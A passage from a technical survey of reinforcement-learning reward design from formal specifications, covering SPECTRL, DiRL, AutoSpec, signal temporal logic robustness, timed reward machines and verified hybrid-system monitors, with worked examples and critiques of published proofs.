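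The theorem about this shaping has two parts. If one run had a higher reward than another before shaping, it still does afterwards. If two unfinished runs end at different depths, the deeper one gets at least as much reward. Shaping therefore only separates runs that were previously tied at minus infinity.

In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, each deterministic policy produces a single run, so preserving the order of runs also preserves the optimal policy. With randomness, a policy's value is an average over runs, so the sizes of the differences in reward also matter. Suppose an obstruction sometimes blocks the dry route, so a careful robot gets 0.5 in 95% of runs and ends 4 metres from the depot in the rest, with a reward of −24. Its average is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 24, or about −0.73. A robot that always delivers through the wet corridor averages 0, so the shaped reward ranks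 it higher, although it never satisfies the specification. A larger building would make C larger and widen the difference. The unshaped reward has the same fault in a more extreme form, since any chance of not finishing gives an average of minus infinity.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it shifts every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount. However, it would not have helped augmented random search (ARS), the learner in the 2020 paper. ARS randomly changes a network's weights and compares the total rewards of the resulting runs. Adding the same constant to every total would not change the comparison. SPECTRL's shaping can guide ARS because it changes how the totals compare. *DistSPECTRL* (2022) notes the drawback that it is not obvious how to use these whole-run rewards with common algorithms such as PPO.

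### Seven navigation tasks

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a simulated robot moving in a two-dimensional plane with a square obstacle. Each run lasted at most 40 steps, and the robot's movements had random errors. The tasks ranged from reaching one point to visiting five points in order, and one also required the robot not to run out of fuel. They compared SPECTRL with TLTL, which uses the degree of satisfaction of a whole temporal formula as the reward, with a constrained learning method called CCE, and with a version of SPECTRL that lacked the shaping for unfinished runs.

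SPECTRL's success rate came close to 100% in every run on the first five tasks, and in four of five runs on the two longest. The published curves leave out the best and worst of the five runs for each task, so they do not show the failed runs. TLTL did about as well on three of the simpler tasks in at least some runs. CCE performed worse when the robot had to keep track of both the obstacle and its fuel.

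Both competing methods did badly on the three longest tasks, but those tasks require memory, which their policies lacked. This comparison therefore shows the value of the monitor's memory more than the value of the shaping. The unshaped version of SPECTRL is a better test of the shaping because it has the same monitor. This version could learn only if a random policy happened to reach a final monitor state, which became less likely as the sequences got longer.

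### Choosing the wrong room

The 2020 paper concluded that SPECTRL scales well with the size of the specification, but its experiments tested this only by adding more points to a sequence. Tasks with choices are harder. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot in the bottom-left corner of a nine-room building. It has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle on the way to the top-left.

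The bottom-right room is easier to reach, but it has no direct way to the top-right. SPECTRL treats both rooms as equal progress, so a learner that finds the easy room first is likely to get stuck there. The 2025 tutorial calls this myopic learning. The formula doesn't describe the walls, so the agent has to discover which room to go through.

The 2021 paper's solution, DiRL, turns the formula into a graph. Each node is a region the robot may have to reach, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next while keeping to the constraints. The graph has at most one more node than the formula has operators. DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge, estimates its probability of success p from sample runs, and gives the edge a weight of −log p. Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product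 of probabilities.

Suppose the trained policies succeed with these probabilities:

| Path | First edge | Second edge | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top-left room | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Through the bottom-right room | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DiRL uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, and trains policies as needed during the search. It first trains policies for the two edges out of the starting room. The bottom-right room is then the easiest to reach, so DiRL trains a policy for the edge from there to the top-right room, but this policy almost always fails. DiRL then returns to the top-left room, trains a policy for the remaining edge and chooses the path through that room.

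This order also provides the realistic starting positions that a policy for the second edge needs, because DiRL takes them from the places where the first policy arrives. To do this, DiRL restarts the simulator from states it has already visited, which is impossible with a physical robot. The DiRL paper suggests running the earlier policies again to get back to such states, which takes more steps.

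### Rewards for a single edge

Within each edge, DiRL gives a reward at every step. One part of the reward measures how well the target condition holds, and the other is a penalty equal to the safety value whenever that value is negative. The 2020 paper's measure for avoiding an area would never produce a penalty here, because it is a distance and so is never negative. The measure has to be negative inside the forbidden area, for example by equalling minus the depth.

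Even then, the penalty may be too small. For the delivery robot, the dry detour means four more steps away from the depot, and each can reduce the total reward more than a single shallow step into the wet corridor would. DiRL is partly protected against this mistake because it calculates p from the original conditions, not the shaped rewards. A policy that always cuts through the wet corridor would have an estimated success rate of 0, so the search would avoid that edge if possible.

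Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the final policy satisfies the formula with at least the probability given by the product of the edges' success probabilities along its path. The policy may still be suboptimal, because each edge policy is trained to maximise its own chance of success and may leave the robot in a part of the region that makes the next edge harder. DiRL also follows the same path from every state in a region, although the best path may depend on where in the region the robot is.

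### Results on rooms and a robot arm

The main experiments used a building with 16 rooms. In each stage of a task, the robot had to reach the room at the opposite corner of a rectangle by passing through one of the other two corner rooms. The longest tasks had four stages and 16 edges in the graph. DiRL learned good policies for all the tasks, and the number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. None of the other methods, which included SPECTRL, TLTL and two methods based on reward machines, got beyond one stage. DiRL also did well when the experimenters blocked some of the doors.

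In a second environment, a simulated robot arm had to move above a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target. DiRL learned this task and two variants in fewer than 400,000 steps, while the other methods were ineffective. SPECTRL already had memory and shaped rewards, so dividing the task and planning over the parts probably explain much of the improvement. But unlike most of the other methods, DiRL could also restart from intermediate states, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

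With a fixed time limit, a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise keeps its guarantees. In their 2025 tutorial, however, Jothimurugan and colleagues consider this reward impractical for complex tasks, partly because it does not address myopic learning. They recommend DiRL because it scales well, though they acknowledge that it does not guarantee an optimal policy.

### Correct specifications that are hard to learn from

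A formula can specify a task correctly and still give DiRL too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of an intermediate region that includes a trap. The robot completes the first subtask by entering the region, but if it enters the trap, it can never finish the second.

Their tool, AutoSpec, finds edges with a low success rate and uses recorded runs to change the graph. It can shrink a target region to the part the robot has reached, enlarge the area to avoid, add a waypoint halfway, remove bad starting positions, or add a detour through another region. They prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20% to about 60%, and average running time rose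 from about 240 to 390 seconds.

Tests of single changes showed similar gains. Adding a waypoint raised the success rate from 20% to 90%, and removing bad starting positions raised it from 40% to 80%. The second gain is harder to interpret because it depends on where the region falls in the task. The previous policy can learn to arrive in the better part of the region if the robot reaches it during the task. But if the whole task starts there, removing the bad positions raises the success rate without making the robot any better at the original task.

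AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. With LSTS, a learning method that spreads training across all the edges at once, three of the subtasks in a 100-room building had a success rate of 0, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

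## Rewards from signal temporal logic

SPECTRL measures how well each basic condition holds and combines the measurements when a run ends. Signal temporal logic (STL) does the same for every formula in a full temporal logic, including formulas with deadlines. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals, such as the speed of a vehicle. Later researchers added numerical scores, which can serve as rewards.

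### Formulas with margins and deadlines

The basic parts of an STL formula are inequalities over measured quantities, such as speed ≤ 2. Designers modify and combine them with "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time interval. For example, "eventually[0,4] distance ≤ 1" means the distance must be 1 or less at some point in the next four seconds.

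The robustness of a formula is a number that says by how much a trace satisfies or violates it. The definition builds up from the inequalities:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f ≤ c | c minus the value of f at time t |
| not φ | Minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| always[a,b] φ | The smallest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
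| eventually[a,b] φ | The largest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | For each time t′ from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and φ's lowest value before t′; the robustness is the largest result |

A trace satisfies a formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. "And" takes the smaller of its parts' robustness values because one failed part violates the whole formula.

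Suppose the delivery robot must never exceed 2 metres per second and must come within 1 metre of the depot in four seconds:

always[0,5] (speed ≤ 2) and eventually[0,4] (distance ≤ 1)

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 − speed | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Distance | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 − distance | −5.0 | −4.0 | −2.4 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

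The smallest speed margin is 0.3, and the largest distance margin up to the deadline is 0.5, so the robustness is 0.3. The trace would still satisfy the formula if a disturbance changed the measurements by less than 0.3, an interpretation of robustness that Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) explain in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. With a deadline of three seconds, the robustness would be −0.7.

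### Two difficulties with robustness as a reward

Robustness depends on the whole trace, but ordinary learning algorithms add up rewards that depend only on the current step. When the robot is 1.7 metres from the depot, it has to drive straight there if one second is left, but could safely make a detour first if ten seconds are left. Earlier steps matter too, because if the robot has already driven at 2.5 metres per second, its final robustness can be at most −0.5, however well it drives afterwards.

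The minimum also hides progress on every part except the worst. With the three-second deadline, the run above scores −0.7 because the robot is late. If it had also exceeded the speed limit by 0.6, the score would still be −0.7, so the learner would get no credit for slowing down. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem and look for a better way to score "and". One existing alternative uses a geometric mean when all parts are positive. It combines margins of 0.3 and 0.5 into a score of √(1.3 × 1.5) − 1, or about 0.40, which rises when either part improves.

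Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that no replacement for the minimum can be smooth everywhere if it has the correct sign and gives the value ρ whenever every part equals ρ. Suppose one part is 0 and the other is positive. A tiny change in the first part switches the formula between satisfied and violated, so the combined score must be 0. Starting from two parts at 0, raising either one alone therefore leaves the score at 0. In a smooth function, small effects add up, so raising both parts by a tiny amount ε would change the score by much less than ε. But the score should then be ε. Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore require smoothness only where a single part has the lowest value, and their new measure sped up learning in a case study.

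### Truncated linear temporal logic

The simplest response to the history problem is to give the agent a single reward at the end of each episode, equal to the robustness of the whole trace. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) do this in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. Their language, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), scores formulas in the same way as STL. They made time limits optional because a designer who has to set one for every subtask may set one that the robot's hardware cannot meet. TLTL is one of the methods that SPECTRL later outperformed on long tasks.

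They compared TLTL with two hand-written rewards on a simulated arm with three joints. One reward gave fixed values for reaching goals and entering obstacles, and the other was a sum of distances with tuned weights. When the arm had to reach one goal, the distance reward worked about as well as TLTL. When it had to visit three goals in order, TLTL did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed values. All the scores were TLTL robustness, which gives an advantage to the agents trained on it, although a positive score does mean that the arm completed the task.

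A physical Baxter robot also learned to put bread in a toaster. The formula required it to avoid the table and the toaster's body, reach the slot, and keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. After 80 training rounds, each with 10 attempts of about six seconds, the TLTL policy succeeded in all 10 test trials. The policy trained on a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open the gripper.

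Li and colleagues see an advantage in using the minimum because it makes the agent work on whichever part currently limits its score. This seems right only when the parts have comparable scales. The gripper's position ranged from 0 to 100, so they had to rescale it by hand to stop it from dominating the other parts.

### Adding recent history to the state

A single reward at the end gives the learner little information about which actions helped. To reward every step instead, Aksaray and colleagues include the last few positions in the agent's state. Their method covers formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ", where a short stretch of the trace is enough to score φ. If φ looks two steps ahead, the state contains three consecutive positions.

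Ordinary Q-learning maximises a sum, not a maximum or a minimum. For "eventually φ", the reward at each step is therefore e^(βr), where r is the robustness of φ on the recorded stretch. When β is large, the largest term dominates the sum. Over n steps, (1/β) log Σ e^(βr) is at least the largest r and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β, which is about 0.04 for eight steps at β = 50. For "always φ", the reward is −e^(−βr), so the step with the lowest r dominates.

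They prove a bound on the loss from this approximation, but the proof treats maximising the average exponential as the same as maximising the average of its logarithm. The two are equivalent only if each policy always produces the same trace. Suppose one policy always has a best robustness of 0.5, while another reaches 1 in 1% of runs and fails with −1 in the other 99%. At β = 50, the second policy's average reward is about 700 million times as high as the first's.

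The experiments used small grids where the agent occasionally moved in the wrong direction. They compared this reward with a similar one that registers only whether φ holds:

| Task | Reward based on | Satisfaction rate | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a region within 7 steps | Satisfaction | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| Reach a region within 7 steps | Robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Keep visiting two regions | Satisfaction | 0.732 | 0.084 |
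| Keep visiting two regions | Robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

Aksaray and colleagues attribute the gap on the harder task to partial credit. A run that almost meets the requirement gets a higher reward than one that fails badly, so the learner can improve before it ever succeeds. The same group had found a larger gap a year earlier in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015). After 1,200 episodes on a similar task, the policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in every test, while the policy trained on satisfaction alone never did.

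The number of possible histories grows steeply with their length. The harder grid had 16 positions and 676 possible sequences of three positions. A formula that extends ten steps ahead would need sequences of eleven positions, and the same grid has about 3.3 billion of those.

### Rewards from partial traces

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object that a single score for a whole episode affects good and bad steps equally. They divide the episode into windows. At the end of each window, the software rewards each step in it with the formula's robustness from that step to the window's end. The state need not include history, so the method works with ordinary deep learning algorithms.

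In one of their examples, the cart-pole task, the usual reward allows the cart to drift slowly until time runs out. Their formula also requires the cart to keep returning almost to a standstill. Agents that used it balanced the pole for longer early in training. In a second experiment, a simulated drone had to fly to a goal, and the formula-based agent again did better than one with a hand-tuned reward. But that comparison scored each agent by its own reward, rescaled, so it is weak evidence that the drone flew better. They don't report how often the agents satisfied the formula in either task.

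The window can also change what the reward means. Suppose the formula for the delivery robot's trace is "always (speed ≤ 2 and eventually distance ≤ 1)". If the window ends at three seconds, the last step gets −0.7 because the robot has not yet arrived. If the window ends at five seconds, the same step gets 0.8. The mismatch was more serious in the drone experiment, where the formula allowed five seconds to reach the goal but the window of 100 steps, at 5 milliseconds each, lasted only half a second. The reward therefore measured how close the drone would come within half a second at most, and did not show whether it would meet the deadline.

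### Expected robustness and reliability

Even a learner that could maximise expected robustness perfectly might choose an unreliable policy. Suppose the delivery robot must come within 1 metre of a loading point, which it can approach from two sides. From the near side, it always stops 0.8 metres away. From the far side, it usually gets within 0.1 metres, but in 20% of runs a closed gate stops it 1.3 metres away.

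| Policy | Robustness | Expected robustness | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near side | 0.2 in every run | 0.20 | 100% |
| Far side | 0.9 in 80% of runs, −0.3 in 20% | 0.66 | 80% |

Expected robustness is higher on the far side because a large margin in most runs outweighs a small failure in the others. A policy that usually succeeds can also score worse than one that never does if its rare failures are large, as with SPECTRL's shaped rewards.

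Jones and colleagues offer a proof that, for certain "eventually" formulas, maximising expected robustness also maximises the chance of success. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that robustness increases as the agent goes deeper into the target region. An example like the one above can satisfy this assumption, so the result cannot hold as stated. The proof raises the probability of success while keeping the depth of successful runs fixed, which leaves out policies that succeed less often but go deeper when they succeed. Partial credit can still guide a learner, but designers should choose the final policy by its measured satisfaction rate.

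### Reward machines with clocks

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) avoids expected robustness for this reason and aims for a high probability of satisfaction. It also replaces the stored history with a compact memory. An untimed reward machine can record that the robot has left a region, but not how long ago. The paper's machines add clocks, which are variables that increase with time until the machine resets them to zero.

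Their example has a target region from position 3 to position 5. From some point on, whenever the robot is outside the region, it must be back within one second. Software translates this formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton, with five states that can be called waiting, guarding, returning, met and missed. It works as follows:

1. The automaton starts in "waiting". The agent takes an extra action to declare that the rule will hold from now on, which moves the automaton to "guarding".
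2. If the robot is outside the region, the automaton splits into two copies. One stays in "guarding" to watch for later departures, and the other enters "returning" with its clock at zero.
3. If the robot is back within one second, the second copy moves to "met". Otherwise it moves to "missed" and stays there.

"Guarding" and "met" are accepting states. "Alternating" means the automaton has two kinds of branches. At an "or", the agent chooses which branch to follow, and that branch has to succeed. At an "and", the automaton splits into copies, one for each branch, and every copy has to succeed. "One-clock" means each copy needs only one clock, although many copies may run at once.

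The reward machine stores these copies as a list of clock values and the fraction of the total weight in each automaton state. When a copy splits, the new copies share its weight equally. The reward is a constant r times the total weight in accepting states. The discount factor for later rewards is 1 − r after an accepting state and 1 − r² after any other, as in the two-discount scheme for linear temporal logic.

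The machine also treats measurements as slightly uncertain. In the example, "inside" counts as 0.5 true on the boundary and fully true only at least 0.5 inside it. With r = 0.1, a short run from the paper gives these results:

| Position | Seconds since last observation | "Inside" | Guarding | Returning | Met | Missed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
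| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The agent makes its declaration at the first observation. At 3.1, the robot counts as outside with weight 0.4, and half of that weight, 0.2, starts a clock. By the last observation the clock has reached 1.2 seconds, so the 0.1 still in "returning" moves to "missed". The robot was inside the region at 3.1, 5.0 and 3.8, so it never broke the rule after the declaration took effect, but it has permanently lost a tenth of its future reward. This possible loss gives the agent a reason to stay well inside the boundary.

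### What a return of 1 guarantees

The main theorem is that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. As in the scheme for linear temporal logic, the highest possible return is 1, so an expected return of 1 means that almost every run returns exactly 1. A run returns 1 only if it gets the full reward at every step, which requires all the weight to be in accepting states all the time, so no copy can fail.

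This condition is much stricter than satisfying the formula. Any time spent in a non-accepting state lowers the return, so a robot that needs ten steps to reach its goal gets a return of at most about 0.90 when r = 0.1, even if it always succeeds. No policy meets the theorem's condition for such tasks.

A policy can have a return slightly below 1 and no chance of satisfying the formula. For example, if a rule must always hold, a policy that obeys it for 50 steps and is then certain to miss a deadline still returns more than 0.99 at r = 0.1. Reducing r does not fully solve this problem, because when one of two equal copies fails permanently, the other can keep earning half the reward forever. Bozkurt and colleagues describe the expected return as a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction, but that bound does not hold when averaging over copies.

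The list of clocks can also grow without limit, because each new deadline may need its own entry. The construction therefore fixes the list's length and treats any weight that does not fit as a failure. This keeps the theorem true but can penalise a good policy for having too many deadlines at once.

### Experiments with timed reward machines

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method in five simulated environments: a cart-pole, two robot arms that reach for or push objects, a larger manipulator and a robotic hand. In each, they rescaled a horizontal position x so that the same two formulas applied. The simpler formula required the agent to reach x > 3 and then x < −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The full formula also required it to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of visiting either target.

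The baselines used STL robustness as their reward. Some had the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x added to their state, and another used a recurrent neural network, which can learn what past information to keep. All methods used PPO for 400,000 steps, with five random seeds.

| Method | Satisfaction rate on the simpler formula | Satisfaction rate on the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reward machine | Quickly reached 1 | Optimal or nearly so |
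| The same machine without softened boundaries | Quickly reached 1 | Optimal or nearly so |
| Stored history or recurrent network | Lower, except on the larger manipulator, where it was competitive | Much lower than on the simpler formula |

Softened boundaries made little difference to satisfaction rates but usually increased robustness. The results are good evidence that the whole method works better than learning from robustness with a general-purpose memory. However, the baselines differed in both memory and reward, so the experiments do not show how much each contributed. The experiments also used a discount of 0.99 in all states, whereas the theory uses two discounts.

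The paper's definitions contain two apparent slips. The first defines the robustness of "and" as the larger of the two values instead of the smaller. The experiments must have used the smaller, because the stated maximum score of 1.5 is the best margin available between the target's edge at 3 and the safety limit at 6. The second is in the inequalities for the central region, which require x to be at least 2 and at most −2 at the same time. With these inequalities in the full formula, no agent could visit a target and still succeed.

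### Shorter formulas and moving regions

Designers can also write an ordinary reward machine and use STL only to define its events. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) do this with software that calculates a range for the robustness of an unfinished trace. If the delivery robot's top speed is 3 metres per second, then after two seconds of the trace above, the final robustness must lie between −2.4 and 0.3. The range narrows as the run continues, and an event occurs once one end passes a chosen threshold. They recommend short formulas for events, because the range for a long formula is at first too wide to be useful.

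*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) replaces the formula with a tube before training. The tube is a region that moves and changes size over time, and every trace that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube, the reward at each step is proportional to its radius minus the agent's distance from its centre. The agent needs only the current time in addition to its ordinary state. In one test, a wheeled robot learned to stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another between 33 and 35 seconds, and avoid two obstacles. Computing the tube took about a minute and training took about an hour.

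The tube must fix some choices before the agent has learned what it can do. In one simulation, a spacecraft was allowed to pass through either of two regions, but a tube that guarantees success has to lead through one of them, even if the other is easier to reach.

The reward is also weaker than the guarantee, because it can be positive when the agent is outside the tube. For a box-shaped tube, the reward adds the margins in each dimension, so with equal weights an agent that is 0.2 outside in one dimension and 0.5 inside in another earns a positive reward. In the cart-pole test, which used such a tube, the cart briefly left the tube between 10 and 12 seconds. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that it recovered smoothly, whereas a conventional tube controller could have failed completely, but they accept that even a brief exit could cause a collision in a safety-critical system.

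## Rewards from verified hybrid systems models: differential dynamic logic

The robustness of "never exceed the speed limit" turns negative only when the vehicle is already too fast, and by then it is too late to start braking. *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023) derives a reward from a model of how the vehicle moves, so the reward reacts earlier. The model describes a hybrid system, in which a controller makes discrete decisions while physical quantities such as speed change continuously. A theorem prover checks that the model is safe before the designer uses it for training.

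### Hybrid programs

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, describes hybrid systems as programs built from these parts:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Give x the value of e |
| x := * | Give x any real value |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| {x′ = f & Q} | Let x change at rate f for any length of time while Q stays true |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Run α any number of times |

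Suppose the delivery robot is on a straight corridor, p metres from a patch of wet floor. Its controller chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds, and a negative velocity takes it towards the patch. The following program adapts an example from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*:

```
( v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0);
  t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T} )*
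```

The first line allows any velocity that keeps the robot off the wet floor for the next T seconds. The second line describes the motion, with a clock t that forces the program back to the controller within T seconds.

In dL, [α]P means that P holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one. The safety claim is that if T and p are positive at the start, then [program] p > 0. The proof is by induction. If p is positive before a cycle, the robot's position during the cycle lies between p and p + Tv, which are both positive, so p is still positive afterwards. The proof covers any number of cycles and every positive T and starting distance. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks such proofs step by step, and users usually have to guide it through the harder ones.

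A test discards every run that fails it. If no velocity could pass the test in the first line, the program would never complete a cycle and the safety claim would be vacuous. The designer therefore also needs to check that the controller always has at least one permitted choice.

### From a proof to a runtime check

The proof covers every controller that chooses permitted velocities, but a neural network may choose others. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks the network's choices by comparing the state before a step with the state after it and testing whether the program α could have made that change. If x stands for the old values and x⁺ for the new ones, the test in dL is whether ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) holds.

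Answering this directly would mean searching through the program's choices and solving its differential equations while the robot drives. ModelPlex uses theorem proving to do that work in advance, and produces a formula that contains only arithmetic and logical connectives. For the robot's controller, the formula is

p⁺ = p and t⁺ = 0 and p + Tv⁺ > 0

At 0.3 metres from the patch with T = 0.2 seconds, any velocity above −1.5 metres per second passes. The software only has to insert the measured numbers.

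This formula is a controller monitor, which checks a decision before the machine carries it out. ModelPlex can also produce a model monitor, which checks whether the observed motion fits the differential equations, and a prediction monitor, which checks whether a decision would stay safe if the motion deviated from the model by a limited amount. Qian and Mitsch build their rewards using only the controller monitor.

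### Margins instead of verdicts

Qian and Mitsch convert a monitor's true-or-false result into a numerical margin using mostly the same rules as robustness in signal temporal logic, so a comparison θ ≥ 0 or θ > 0 becomes the value of θ.

An equality such as "acceleration = −3" has a margin of 0 when it holds, so taking the smaller margin for "and" would hide every improvement in the conditions joined to it. For "θ = 0 and ψ", Qian and Mitsch therefore use the margin of ψ if the equality holds and −|θ| if it does not.

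They prove by induction on the structure of the formula that a positive margin means the monitor is true and a negative margin means it is false. A margin of 0 is inconclusive in general, because θ ≥ 0 and θ > 0 have the same margin but different verdicts at θ = 0. For a monitor without negation, 0 always means true if it uses only ≥ and =, and always means false if it uses only strict comparisons.

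### When the train has to brake

The main example comes from a verified model of the European train control system. A train at position p has speed v and acceleration a. A new speed limit d starts at position e. The train can accelerate at up to A and brake at up to B, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions.

```
( ( ?(v ≤ vdes); a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)
    ∪ ?(v ≥ vdes); a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ 0) );
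  if (e − p ≤ S) then a := −B;
  t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*
```

The first two lines choose an acceleration suited to the desired cruising speed, vdes. The third line is the train protection, which overrides that choice with full braking once the new limit is within the distance

S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

The first term is the distance the train needs to slow from v to d. The second allows for the delay before the next decision. In the worst case, the train accelerates during that time and travels Aε²/2 + vε. It then needs a further A/B times that distance to lose the extra speed.

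Consider a train travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a speed limit of 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). If A = B = 3 m/s² and the cycle is 0.1 seconds, S is 46.1 + 4.0 metres, so the train must start braking about 50 metres before the limit begins.

The monitor for this controller is true if the chosen acceleration fits at least one of three cases:

- **Cruising:** 0 ≤ v ≤ vdes, −B ≤ a ≤ A and e − p > S
- **Too fast:** 0 ≤ vdes ≤ v, −B ≤ a ≤ 0 and e − p > S
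- **Full braking:** v ≥ 0, a = −B and e − p ≤ S

The overall margin is the largest of the three cases' margins. These are the values for the same train if the current limit is 22.2 metres per second (80 km/h):

| Distance to the lower limit | Acceleration | Cruising | Too fast | Full braking | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +1 | 2.0 | −2.2 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 m | +1 | −10.2 | −10.2 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
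| 40 m | −2.9 | −10.2 | −10.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 40 m | −3 | −10.2 | −10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 10 m | −3 | −40.2 | −40.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The train is below the current limit in every row, but accelerating at 40 metres already has a negative margin. A learner can therefore get useful feedback several seconds before it breaks the new limit.

The table also shows two weaknesses. First, the rule for equalities makes the margin jump from −0.1 to 10.2 when braking reaches exactly 3, a value that a learner choosing from a continuous range may seldom hit. Second, the train with the best margin can no longer slow down in time. Even with full braking, it will reach the 40 km/h limit at 18.4 metres per second, or 66 km/h. The monitor is true because full braking is the permitted choice, but the proof covers only trains that start with enough room to brake.

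### From margin to reward

Qian and Mitsch combine the margin with a goal-oriented reward, which encourages the agent to make progress. If the monitor is true, the agent gets only the goal reward. If it is false, the software adds the negative margin. They ignore positive margins because rewarding them could make the agent too cautious.

They test this in a driving simulator that Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues (2021), in *LongiControl*, designed for training on an ordinary notebook computer. Its standard reward subtracts four penalties at every step:

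| Penalty | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the speed limit | \|v − limit\| / limit | 1 |
| Energy use | Estimated consumption | 0.5 |
| Jerk | Change in acceleration / 0.1 s | 1 |
| Speeding | 1 if v is above the limit, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Qian and Mitsch replace the speeding penalty with the monitor's margin, which does not always penalise speeding because the monitor treats the current limit only as a desired cruising speed. A car that holds steady at 2 metres per second above the limit satisfies the "too fast" case, which only forbids accelerating. The old penalty would have subtracted 1 from its reward at every step, but the margin is 0. The penalty for distance from the limit still applies, though at a limit of 20 metres per second it is only 0.1 per step.

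### Scaling functions

The margins in the table come from a mixture of metres, metres per second and metres per second squared, so their sizes say little about their importance. Qian and Mitsch let the designer adjust them with a scaling function C, which must satisfy two conditions: C(0) = 0, and C(r) has the same sign as r for every other r. They give three examples:

| Margin r | Strong penalty (r³ if negative) | Boundary preference (1/r if positive) | Distance preference (e^(−(r − 1.5)²) if positive) |
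|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.11 |
| −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −8 | −2 | −2 |

The "strong penalty" cubes the violation, which makes it larger only if it is greater than 1. A violation of 2 becomes 8, but one of 0.5 becomes 0.125, so the effect depends on the units. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 m/s is the same as exceeding it by 1.8 km/h, which becomes about 5.8 when cubed. Converting from m/s to km/h multiplies the original margin by 3.6 but the cubed margin by about 47.

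Component-wise scaling applies C only to terms whose variables all belong to a chosen set, such as the terms that compare v with vdes. The overall sign stays the same because each term keeps its sign, and the sign of a minimum or maximum depends only on the signs of its terms.

Qian and Mitsch use this to emphasise speed. For speeding, they take the cube root of violations smaller than 1 and the cube of larger ones, so 0.5 becomes 0.79 and 2 becomes 8. This corrects the weakness of the plain cube, which shrinks violations smaller than 1. For driving slower than the limit, they do the reverse, so 0.5 becomes 0.125 and 2 becomes 1.26. The paper swaps the two functions in the line that applies them, but this looks like a misprint because the definitions and plots agree with each other.

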